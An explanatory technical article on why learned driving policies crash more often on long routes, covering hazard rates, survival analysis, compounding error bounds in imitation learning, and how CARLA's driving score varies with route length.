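# How Learned Driving Policies Fail over Long Routes, and Why Crash Risk Depends on Distance Travelled

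## Learned driving policies and the arithmetic of crash risk

A learned driving policy is a neural network that steers a car and controls its speed. Engineers train the network rather than writing its driving rules by hand. They train it on recordings of how a human or an expert program drove, or let it drive in a simulator and reward it for good outcomes. Much of the published research tests such policies only in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody, though some groups also run them in real vehicles.

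A policy that crashes occasionally will crash on a larger share of long routes than of short ones, because a car that drives 50 km has more opportunities to hit something than a car that drives 1 km. This is true even if the fortieth kilometre is no more dangerous than the first. The risk per kilometre may also change along the route, and separating that effect from the effect of distance takes some definitions and a little probability.

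### What goes into a policy and what comes out

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual learned driving policy as a single network that takes in camera images, a navigation command and the car's own state, such as its speed, and outputs the path the car should follow next. Early policies turned the pixels from a front-facing camera directly into steering and pedal commands. Most newer ones produce a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds, which a simple controller turns into steering and speed.

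Much of this research runs on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* allows a policy up to eight cameras, two laser scanners, four radars, satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The policy also receives its route as a list of points, each with a command such as turning left at the intersection or moving one lane to the right. Consecutive points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the list gives very little detail about how to drive between them. A point on the route ahead that the policy receives as its navigation instruction is called a target point. Some research policies skip the sensors and get the positions of lanes and nearby cars directly from the simulator, which the leaderboard forbids.

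In the notation of *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a policy predicts H future actions, the car carries out only the first k, and the policy then receives a new observation and plans again. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), policies replan every 0.25 seconds in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes. At that rate an hour of driving requires 14,400 plans, and each starts from where the earlier ones left the car.

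### Two ways of training

In imitation learning the training data are N pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's response yᵢ, which may be an action or a trajectory. Training adjusts the network π to make the average discrepancy L between its output and the expert's as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

This loss penalises a plan only for differing from the expert's, whether the difference would have led to a crash or to a slightly different position within the lane. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can be equally far from the expert's while only one of them involves hard braking. The observations also come from the expert's own driving, and an expert rarely gets into trouble, so the data contain few examples of getting out of it. When the trained policy drives, it can meet situations that its training data hardly cover, a difference known as distribution shift.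 If its own small mistakes lead to those situations, and further mistakes are more likely there, the errors compound. One remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the policy drives, an expert labels the situations it reached with the correct response, and engineers retrain the policy on them.

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answers with a score. The policy drives, each step t yields a numerical reward rₜ, and training raises the expected value of the total

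Σ γᵗ rₜ

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. Typical rewards for driving combine collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress along the route and smoothness. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the weights fix how much progress is worth how much danger. The two methods often appear together, with imitation producing a competent policy and reinforcement learning refining it.

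### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded moment of driving and proposes a plan. The test scores the plan, often by its distance from what the recorded driver did, then moves to the next recorded moment regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan, so the next observation depends on where the car ends up.

*DriveE2E* (2025) sorts benchmarks by what moves the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In open loop, a recording supplies both. In a typical closed-loop simulator, a traffic algorithm moves the other cars and the simulator generates the camera images. The DriveE2E benchmark falls in between, because its images respond to the test car while the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and cannot brake for it. A collision there may be one that an attentive human in the other car would have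 avoided. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is also intermediate. In its first version, the policy plans once from a recorded observation, and the test then simulates the car following that plan for a few seconds. Yang and colleagues count this as open loop because the policy gets no feedback during that time.

Crash risk over distance is meaningful only in a closed loop. An open-loop test puts the car back on the expert's path at every moment, so a swerve at kilometre 11 can never cause a crash at kilometre 12.

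### What counts as a failure

A drive can fail in four ways: the car hits something, leaves the road, leaves the prescribed route, or gets stuck. Benchmarks roughly agree on this list but differ on the thresholds and on which events end the run. In *VectorWorld* (2026), a run ends when the car collides with another road user, strays too far from its route, completes the route, or runs out of time. *InDRiVE* (2025) also ends the run if the car drives in the wrong direction, stays below 1 km/h for a minute, or touches a lane marking even once.

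Results in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders photorealistic camera images with neural networks, depend heavily on how failure is defined. In the challenge that *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes, scoring stops at the first collision or departure from the road. A drive earns zero if the car hits something with its front or side, leaves the road, or strays more than 4 m from the recorded path; the car is not at fault if another vehicle hits it from behind. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) also counts only front and side collisions as the car's fault, but it ends the valid part of each drive at the first collision of any type. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, defines success more strictly. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a route succeeds only if the car finishes it without an infraction, which is any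 event that the benchmark penalises, such as running a red light at an empty crossroads.

CARLA's own leaderboard, by contrast, deducts points for a collision and lets the car drive on. It ends a run if the car deviates more than 30 m from the route, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds or exceeds the time limit, or if the policy's software breaks. It reports infractions per kilometre, and one mistake can add several. For example, a car that clips a barrier may then hit another vehicle because the first impact left it in an awkward position. Tests that stop at the first serious failure avoid this double counting. They don't show what the car would have done afterwards, but that information isn't needed to study first failures.

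### The hazard rate and the survival curve

Statisticians who study the lifetimes of patients or machine parts have long had tools for events that end an observation. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) applied these tools to drives in CARLA, measuring each drive by time. The same definitions apply when drives are measured by distance.

Let D be the distance at which a drive first fails. The survival curve S(d) is the probability that D exceeds d, or in plain terms the share of drives still free of failure after d kilometres. The hazard rate h(d) is the chance of a first failure in the next short stretch of road, per kilometre, among drives that have had none so far:

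h(d) = lim Pr(d ≤ D < d + Δ | D ≥ d) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero

The condition after the vertical bar is the important part. Drives that have already failed no longer count, either among the failures or among the cars that could fail. Adding up the hazard along the road gives the survival curve,

S(d) = exp(−∫₀ᵈ h(x) dx)

and the probability of having failed by distance d is 1 − S(d).

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant 0.05 per kilometre, so the integral is 0.05 × d. The probability of a crash is then 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9%, over 1 km, 39% over 10 km, and 92% over 50 km. Every kilometre is equally risky, so the rising percentages don't mean that the policy gets worse on long drives. A car that has driven 40 km without crashing has the same 4.9% chance of crashing in its next kilometre as a car that has just set off.

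Raw counts of crashes by position can make later kilometres look safer than they are, because fewer cars reach them. Of 1,000 drives under this constant hazard, about 49 crash in the first kilometre and only about 7 in the forty-first. But only 135 cars reach the start of the forty-first, so about 5% of the cars that enter either kilometre crash in it.

A constant hazard has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Half the drives have failed after ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9 km. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same model to software agents on tasks of different lengths. Under this model, the length at which 80% still succeed should be about a third of the length at which 50% do. Here the two distances are 4.5 and 13.9 km. If the ratio in the data is clearly different, a single constant hazard does not describe them, but the ratio alone is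 not enough to identify a better model.

### A route as a string of segments

Real roads are not uniform, and it is often easier to think in pieces. Krumm and Horvitz (2017), in *Risk-Aware Planning*, built such a model for ordinary cars with human drivers in Minneapolis. They trained a classifier on 15,401 reported crashes to estimate how likely a crash was on a given road segment in a given hour, from features such as traffic volume, curvature, weather and the angle of the sun. Dividing by the number of vehicles on the segment, and rescaling so that the city's expected total matched its historical record, gave each segment i a crash probability pᵢ for a single car. They then treated a route as a series of independent trials, one per segment. The car survives the route if it survives every segment, so the probability of a crash somewhere along the way is

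1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100 segments of 100 m each and a crash probability of 0.005 on each segment, the probability of a crash over 10 km is 39%. A constant hazard of 0.05 per kilometre also gives 39%. As the segments shrink, the product approaches the exponential formula.

Krumm and Horvitz used the model to ask when a longer route is the safer choice. If the segments of a detour are half as dangerous as those of the direct road, the detour is safer as long as it has less than about twice as many of them. Beyond that, the extra exposure eats up the advantage. (Exposure is the distance driven, or the number of risky situations met, over which one counts failures.)

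The segment form also shows that routes with nearly the same total risk can have it distributed very differently. Suppose 95 of the 100 segments each carry a crash probability of only 0.001, and the other five contain difficult junctions with a probability of 0.08 each. The crash probability for the whole route is 40%, almost the same as before, but about four fifths of the accumulated hazard is now concentrated in 500 m of road. An engineer could not tell the two routes apart from the total alone, but could easily do so with the position of each crash.

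Two features of the model need care when the driver is a learned policy. First, Krumm and Horvitz assigned probabilities to stretches of road and deferred turns and merges, as separate sources of risk, to future work. Second, the model treats trials as independent, so the order of the segments doesn't affect the result, and a roundabout adds the same risk at the start of the drive as at the end. If errors compound, the order does matter, because the risk on a segment depends on the state in which the car enters it. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) takes a step toward modelling this dependence by using a survival probability whose event rate depends on the current state and is higher in dangerous situations.

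### How a mixture of routes misleads

Suppose half the routes in a benchmark are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per kilometre, and half are dangerous, with a constant 0.2. An analyst who pools all the drives and computes one hazard for each distance gets an average of the two rates, weighted by the cars still driving. For 1,000 drives:

| Distance | Easy routes still driving | Dangerous routes still driving | Pooled hazard per km |
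|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 500 | 500 | 0.105 |
| 5 km | 476 | 184 | 0.063 |
| 10 km | 452 | 68 | 0.035 |
| 20 km | 409 | 9 | 0.014 |

The pooled hazard falls by two thirds in the first 10 km because cars on the dangerous routes crash, which removes those routes from the count. The risk on each route stays constant, so the fall doesn't mean that the policy drives more safely as a trip goes on.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples of this effect. For instance, the rate at which released convicts reoffend declines with time since release, which could happen even if no individual's risk changes, provided some are reformed and others incorrigible. In these examples the observed rate drifts towards that of the more robust group, because that group makes up more and more of the survivors. The paper also shows that a pooled rate can fall for a while even as the rate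 in every subgroup rises. The same happens in the driving example if the hazard on every route rises by 0.001 per kilometre for each kilometre already driven. After 10 km the hazard on an easy route has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 and the dangerous routes have also become worse, but the pooled hazard has dropped from 0.105 to about 0.045. A falling pooled curve is therefore poor evidence against compounding error.

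Driving the same routes more than once can show whether some are more dangerous than others. In the original mixture, 52% of drives survive 10 km. If all routes were equally dangerous, two independent drives of the same route would both survive that distance with probability 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%. In the mixture the figure is 42%, because two drives of the same route face the same level of danger and so tend to have the same outcome. For the analogous problem of software agents and tasks, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if each task's hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of the same task both survive to a given length equals the chance that one run survives to twice that length. The mixture above matches this result, since 42% of single drives survive 20 km. If the hazard within each task grows in proportion to the length covered, the factor is about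 1.4 instead of 2.

The method assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that repeated runs of one task are independent. A driving benchmark can easily break these assumptions. A simulator that replays nearly the same traffic every time violates the second, which biases the method towards finding a rising hazard where there is none. The data Zhao considers record only whether an agent finished a task of a given length. Driving logs are more informative because they can also record where on the route the car failed.

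### Drives that end before anything goes wrong

When a car completes a 5 km route without incident, we know only that its failure distance is more than 5 km. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Every benchmark with finite routes produces these observations, and they make up most of a good policy's results.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Kowol and colleagues use for the survival curve, multiplies the shares of cars that got past each failure distance, counting only the cars still driving at that point. Suppose that, of ten drives, one fails at 2 km, four complete 5 km routes, one fails at 8 km, and four complete 10 km routes. Nine of ten cars got past 2 km and four of five got past 8 km, so the estimated share of drives that survive 8 km is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting two failures in ten drives would give 80%, which is too high because it assumes that the four short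 drives would have lasted past 8 km. Leaving those four out would give four survivors in six, or 67%, which is too low because it ignores their 5 km of safe driving.

Dividing failures by total distance also accounts for censoring if the hazard is constant. The ten drives cover 70 km in total and contain two failures, which gives a rate of 0.029 failures per kilometre. This rate does not show whether the risk rises or falls during a drive.

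Both calculations assume that the reason a drive ended early is unrelated to the danger it was in. This is usually true when the route simply stops at 5 km, although long routes may also run through different kinds of road than short ones. The assumption often fails for timeouts. If a policy freezes in front of a junction it cannot handle, and the analyst records the timeout as an uneventful end, the analysis leaves out the policy's failure at that junction. Kowol and colleagues had a version of this problem in their simulator, where a safety driver could end a drive by intervening. They had the drivers label the reason for each intervention, with boredom as one of the options, so that they could separate interventions made out of boredom from real failures of perception.

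### Distance, time and junctions

Crash rates can be measured per kilometre or per hour. *Driving on Memory* plots the share of collision-free routes against distance rather than time, to avoid rewarding a model for driving slowly. At a hazard of 0.05 per kilometre, a car averaging 50 km/h has a hazard of 2.5 per hour, while one averaging 25 km/h has a hazard of 1.25 per hour. The slower car's hourly hazard is half as high, but both cars are equally likely to crash on a route of the same length.

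A car standing at a red light adds no kilometres, yet another driver can run into it, so time is a better measure of exposure to that danger than distance. Risk can also be measured per junction. Suppose that every junction carries a 1% risk and the road between junctions carries none. A city route with four junctions per kilometre then has an average hazard of 0.04 per kilometre, and a country road with one junction every two kilometres has 0.005. These figures differ by a factor of eight, although the policy is equally good at junctions on both routes. The choice of denominator therefore determines whether the result reflects the policy or the map. Bench2Drive avoids part of this difficulty by using short routes with one scenario each. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive's designers argue that long routes mix different kinds of failure. However, short routes can reveal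 little about what happens after many kilometres.

### The curve that each explanation predicts

If exposure alone explains why longer routes have more crashes, the risk per kilometre, h(d), is constant, and the total risk approaches certainty as the route gets longer. The simplest kind of distribution shift, where a policy is trained in one town and tested in another, also gives a constant h(d), but a higher one, because the surroundings are unfamiliar from the start of the route.

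If errors compound, the hazard should rise with distance travelled, because the car begins in a position that resembles the training data and each uncorrected mistake takes it further from that data. How steeply the hazard rises, and whether it levels off, depends on how well the policy recovers from mistakes. A policy that steers back to the middle of the lane after each small slip may show no rise.

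If hard situations cause the failures, the failure rate should peak at particular places and be low between them. When those places are at different distances on different routes, pooling the routes can make the curve look flat. If a benchmark's hardest junctions happen to come late, the pooled curve rises, as it would if errors compounded. Starting the car at a different point can distinguish the two explanations. If failures cluster at kilometre 8, for example, the car can start a new drive at kilometre 7. Failures caused by a hard junction will still occur at kilometre 8, after 1 km of driving, whereas accumulated error would need time to build up again.

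The reward function implies how much crash risk a policy will accept at each decision. For example, a policy waiting to turn across traffic might lose g in reward if it waits for the next gap and C if it crashes, with a crash probability p if it turns now. If the policy maximises expected reward, it turns whenever p × C is less than g. With g = 1 and C = 100, it accepts any risk below 1%, whether the junction is the first on the route or the fiftieth. Its hazard per kilometre then rises with the number of such choices per kilometre. A larger C should lower the accepted risk at every junction, provided that training finds a policy that maximises expected reward.

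## The theory of compounding error

The usual argument that a driving policy's errors compound rests on a theorem about behavioral cloning, in which a policy learns only by copying recorded expert behaviour. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost of such a policy, compared with the expert's, can grow with the square of the number of steps. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound for self-driving cars to help explain why a policy can do well in open loop and badly in closed loop. The theorem concerns total cost and does not imply that the risk of a first crash per kilometre keeps rising.

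### Where the square comes from

Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, on whatever measure of bad driving one cares about. On the states that the expert visits, the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the drive. If J stands for the expected total cost, the bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof follows the drive up to the first mistake. An informal version appears in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. As long as the policy has copied the expert at every step, the car is in a state that the expert would also have reached, so the error rate from the expert's data still applies. If εₜ is that error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After the mistake, the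 car may be somewhere the training data never covered. The proof therefore assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, or T − t + 1 in all. Adding up the possibilities gives an extra cost of at most

Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T

The error rates over T steps add up to Tε, and each mistake adds at most T to the total loss, so the expected loss from mistakes is at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of remaining steps it can affect.

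If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the full T²ε is also attainable, for example when all the error is in the first step. The policy then errs at the start with probability Tε, and that error is counted T times, once for each step. The risk of a first mistake is highest at the start of the drive and zero afterwards, so the hazard falls with distance instead of rising.

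A policy that replans four times a second at 36 km/h makes 400 plans per kilometre. If it makes one mistake every 10 km on average, ε is 0.00025. Over 1 km, the bound on extra cost is 40, compared with a maximum possible cost of 400. Over 10 km, both figures are 4,000, so the bound gives no information about drives of 10 km or more.

Growth is therefore quadratic only early in a drive, while Tε is small. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output as the next input. With ε = 0.01, their formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes in 10 steps, 28.7 in 100 and 475.5 in 1,000. The first tenfold increase in length multiplies the mistakes by 55, and the second by only 17. In the long run half of the outputs are wrong, so the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length.

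### DAgger and linear growth

The square appears because the proof has to assume the worst about everything after the first mistake. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to collect data on what happens after that mistake. The policy first trains on the expert's driving. Each further round adds the expert's labels for the states that the policy reached, and the policy trains again on all the examples so far. If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, as in Bagnell's example in *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), the next training set contains the expert's steering from that position.

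The guarantee has two parts. The first is about any policy whose error rate is ε on the states that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of drives in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert's drive, and with t = T it is the policy's. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one policy action. The two differ with the probability of an error at that step, and the difference costs at most u. After T such moves,

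J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Growth is linear in T if u stays small, which happens when the expert can bring the car back to normal within a few steps. If one action can ruin the rest of the drive, u may be as large as T, and growth becomes quadratic again. Drifting half a metre towards the kerb has a small u, but pulling out in front of a lorry may have a large one because even an expert cannot undo a collision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can do better than quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

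The second part of the guarantee is that DAgger finds a suitable policy, and this takes more assumptions:

- The training loss must be bounded and strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.
- If the expert takes the wheel for some of the steps while the policy collects data, that share must shrink quickly towards zero over the rounds.
- The number of rounds must be of order uT, ignoring logarithms, with unlimited driving in each round. With only a few drives per round, the proof needs on the order of u²T² rounds.

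Under these conditions, at least one of the policies, though not necessarily the last, has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on all the states collected. This error can be larger than the error on the expert's own driving, because the policy has to handle more kinds of situations.

The theorem assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it does not strictly cover the driving policies discussed here. Bagnell acknowledges that formal results cover only simpler learners, such as linear predictors, but reports that DAgger also works with more complex ones. In a kart-racing game, a cloned policy fell off the track three or four times per lap however much training data it had, while a policy trained with DAgger eventually almost never fell off.

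### Total cost and the first crash

The T² bound counts a penalty for every step after a mistake. Suppose a car leaves familiar conditions at a constant rate of 0.1 per km, never returns to them, and receives one penalty point for each kilometre it drives afterwards. The expected penalty is 0.048 points after 1 km and 0.187 after 2 km. Doubling the distance almost quadruples the penalty, even though a car still in familiar conditions is as likely to leave them in the second kilometre as in the first. The totals would be the same if every mistake were an instant crash and the car still received one point for each remaining kilometre of the planned route. The crash hazard rate would then be constant, but the expected penalty would still grow quadratically at first.

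If the only question is whether the car crashes, the natural cost is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 for one without. A first mistake can then add at most 1, so the sum in the same proof becomes ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε. The probability of a crash within T steps therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Tε. This bound grows linearly with T, and it holds even for a cloned policy that was trained without DAgger labels and never recovers from a mistake.

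The hazard can change along the route even when the total grows at most linearly with distance. It can start well below the error rate and rise towards it, because a car usually spends some time in unfamiliar situations before it hits something.

### A model with three states

A car in this model is on familiar ground, off it, or crashed. On familiar ground it makes mistakes at a rate of 0.1 per km, and each mistake takes it off. While off, it crashes at a rate of 1 per km. These rates are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any policy. If the car never recovers, the probability that it has crashed by distance d, in kilometres, is

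1 − (e^(−0.1d) − 0.1e^(−d)) / 0.9

This gives a crash probability of 3.6% by 1 km, 10.5% by 2 km and 59% by 10 km. The probability almost triples between 1 and 2 km, so the risk per kilometre is rising. The hazard is zero at the start, 0.062 per km at 1 km, 0.085 at 2 km and 0.099 at 5 km. It never exceeds 0.1, because cars cannot go on crashing faster than they leave familiar ground. After the first few kilometres, even this policy, which never corrects a mistake, has a nearly constant hazard.

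Now let the car recover at a rate of 10 per km while it is off. An excursion lasts 91 m on average and ends in a crash one time in eleven. The hazard settles at about 0.1 × 1/11, or 0.009 per km, and gets to within 4% of that level in the first 300 m. The crash probability at 10 km falls from 59% to about 8.5%. Other recovery rates give the following results:

| Recoveries per km while off | Excursions that end in a crash | Hazard once level, per km | Crashed by 1 km | Crashed by 2 km | Crashed by 10 km |
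|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.100 | 3.6% | 10.5% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.049 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.009 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Recovery lowers the hazard and shortens the distance over which it rises. Bagnell similarly suggests reading T in the theorem as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the full number of decisions. In the third row of the table, that horizon is about 91 m, whether the route is 1 km or 50 km long.

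The model treats all unfamiliar situations alike and assumes that a car that recovers drives as well as one that never made a mistake. A more realistic version might include several degrees of unfamiliarity, with mistakes more frequent at each higher degree. The hazard would then take longer to level off, but it would keep rising along the whole route only if the cars still driving kept getting into less familiar situations without recovering or crashing.

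### Mistakes that the expert's data cover

Whether a policy recovers depends partly on whether its training data contain recoveries. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, built this into the bound. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from limits on what the policy can represent or observe. If the policy can reproduce the expert exactly, training can drive ε to zero and there is nothing left to compound. Otherwise the outcome depends on how much more often the policy visits a state than the expert does. When that ratio is never above some number C, the extra cost of cloning is at most the smaller of

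TCuε and T²ε

If the policy can reach states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains. They argue that quadratic growth is then unavoidable in general unless the expert can label new situations.

If a policy spends 2% of its time within 20 cm of a lane marking and the expert spends 0.1% there, the ratio for that state is 20. Human drivers wander a little within the lane and correct themselves, so their recordings should contain many small recoveries, with a finite C and a small u. A car that can steer back from such a drift should accumulate cost linearly. The same recordings probably contain no example of a car with two wheels on the verge, so the linear bound does not cover that state. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the intermediate case, with an imperfect policy but a finite C, is common in real applications. They propose algorithms for this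 case that use a simulator to correct for the mismatch without new expert labels.

In their own driving example, the policy almost never recovers from its mistake. A policy that receives its previous action as an input learns that braking nearly always follows braking. If it brakes by mistake at a yellow light, that input makes it keep braking. In the three-state model, this policy has a very low recovery rate, but its crash rate while off may also be low, since a stationary car doesn't run into anything. A benchmark would record many of these failures as timeouts.

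### Cloning with longer demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask whether the error of behavior cloning has to grow quadratically with the length of the drive. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They measure error over whole drives, as the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, this probability is the same whichever of the two is driving, because both are in the same states until they first disagree. The shift from the expert's states to the policy's therefore does not increase this measure of error.

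Let R be the range of the total reward for a drive, n the number of demonstrations, and |Π| the number of candidate policies among which training chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The number of steps, T, does not appear explicitly in the bound. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the bound on the shortfall grows linearly with T. If the whole drive earns one point for avoiding a crash, R is 1 and the bound does not grow with T.

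The theorem assumes that each of the n demonstrations is as long as the drive itself. For the same n, a policy tested over 50 km has therefore trained on 50 times as much road as a policy tested over 1 km. For one fixed policy, the chance of at least one disagreement still increases as the route gets longer, and the limit that applies to extra crashes is still Tε.

The result also requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the set of candidates not grow with T. Driving networks usually meet the second condition, because the same network runs at every step. The first condition is doubtful for a human expert, who may hear a siren or remember a road sign that the policy's inputs leave out. If even the best candidate's actions differ from the expert's at some fixed rate, the ordinary cloning bound again contains that rate multiplied by R and T, which is quadratic in T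 when every step carries a reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this situation and still treats quadratic compounding as the main obstacle for offline cloning.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with an expert network and an imitator of the same design, so that the imitator could in principle match the expert. They trained a new imitator for each task length. The shortfall barely changed with length for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and grew only mildly in a top-down car-racing task with obstacles. For a car that can steer back to its lane, the theory removes one reason to expect the shortfall to grow quadratically with route length, but it doesn't account for how often the car recovers. It bounds the chance that the imitator ever disagrees with the expert, and doesn't distinguish a disagreement that the car corrects within a second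 from one that sends it off the road.

### Small errors in steering

All of these bounds are based on whether the policy's action exactly matches the expert's. Steering angle is continuous, so a network almost never reproduces it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right answer from n samples, yet its expected rate of failing to match exactly stays at 100%. The mismatch rate ε is then 1, so the earlier bounds guarantee nothing. It is more useful to ask whether a small error in an action stays small as the car drives on.

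They prove that it may not, even in systems that seem forgiving. In their construction, the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner sees only recordings and does not know the laws of motion. For any learning method that returns a similarly smooth policy, with at most a fixed amount of random noise, there is a case in which the execution error is at least a constant times

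min(1.05^T × ε, cap)

where ε is now the achievable size of the error on the expert's data, and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 after 100 steps, which is 25 seconds at four plans per second. The number 1.05 belongs to the construction and is not an estimate for cars.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other, and the recordings are not enough to identify which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy the learner adopts goes wrong in at least one of the systems, where small errors multiply.

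For a car that steers back to its lane, another result in the paper matters more. If the policy and the car together shrink the effect of a disturbance by a factor ρ per step, up to a constant C, and the policy's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, then the execution error is at most

C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

times the total error on the expert's data. With C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 30, for a drive of any length. The total error itself grows in proportion to the number of steps if the error per step is steady, so the overall growth is linear. A car does not supply this stability by itself, because with the wheel held straight and a slight error in heading it simply drifts out of its lane. The policy has to supply it, and a low training error is no proof that it does.

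Simchowitz and colleagues also find that cloning can avoid the exponential growth if the expert's recordings cover the possible states widely enough and the expert stabilises the system. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, accumulated less error than ordinary cloning. Carrying out four or eight predicted actions before taking a new observation, known as action chunking, reduced the error further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and more exploratory demonstrations, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth. Chunking has a drawback in traffic, since a car that commits to two seconds of steering cannot respond to a pedestrian during that time.

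### Why recovery has to be measured

None of these theorems gives the recovery rate of an actual car, and it is hard to infer from crash counts alone. In the three-state model, for example, one policy might leave familiar ground every 10 km on average and recover from ten excursions out of eleven, while another leaves it every 110 km on average and never recovers. Both settle at a hazard of about 0.009 per km, and over 10 km they crash on 8.5% and 7.9% of drives respectively. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of drives, although better recovery training would greatly improve the first policy, while improving the second means addressing a rare mistake that always leads to a crash.

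An engineer could quickly distinguish them using logs that recorded when each excursion began, how far the car travelled before it returned, and how the excursion ended. An engineer could also deliberately push the car off its line and measure how often and how soon it comes back. The test would have to cover different kinds of mistake, since a policy that corrects a half-metre drift on a straight road may be unable to recover from a wrong line through a junction.

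## Failures counted along simulated routes

A simulator can run the same policy over many routes and log where each failure occurs. Separating exposure from compounding error requires these logs, but most benchmarks publish an average score per policy instead. Route length strongly affects that score, even when the risk per kilometre is constant.

### How route length enters the driving score

CARLA's main measure, the driving score, is route completion (the percentage of the route the car covers) multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. Version 2.1 replaced these rules in 2025 with a different formula, in which a larger coefficient means a heavier penalty.

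| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

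Both versions also penalise a car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it, and neither gives credit for distance driven off the road.

Suppose a policy hits exactly one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 points, under version 2.0. If it stops for good after 2 km, it scores 20 × 0.6², or 7.2 points, which is about twelve times as much for the same collision rate.

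Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. Let I be the factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre, L the length of the route in kilometres, and x the fraction of it that the car completes. The expected score is then roughly

100 × x × I^(xL)

which is highest at x = −1 / (L ln I). Multiplying by L turns this into a distance of −1 / ln I kilometres, and L drops out. With I = 0.6 the best stopping point is 1.96 km, whether the route is 10 km long or 100 km. At distance d, one more short stretch raises route completion in the proportion 1/d per kilometre and lowers the penalty in the proportion −ln I per kilometre, so the gain outweighs the loss only near the start.

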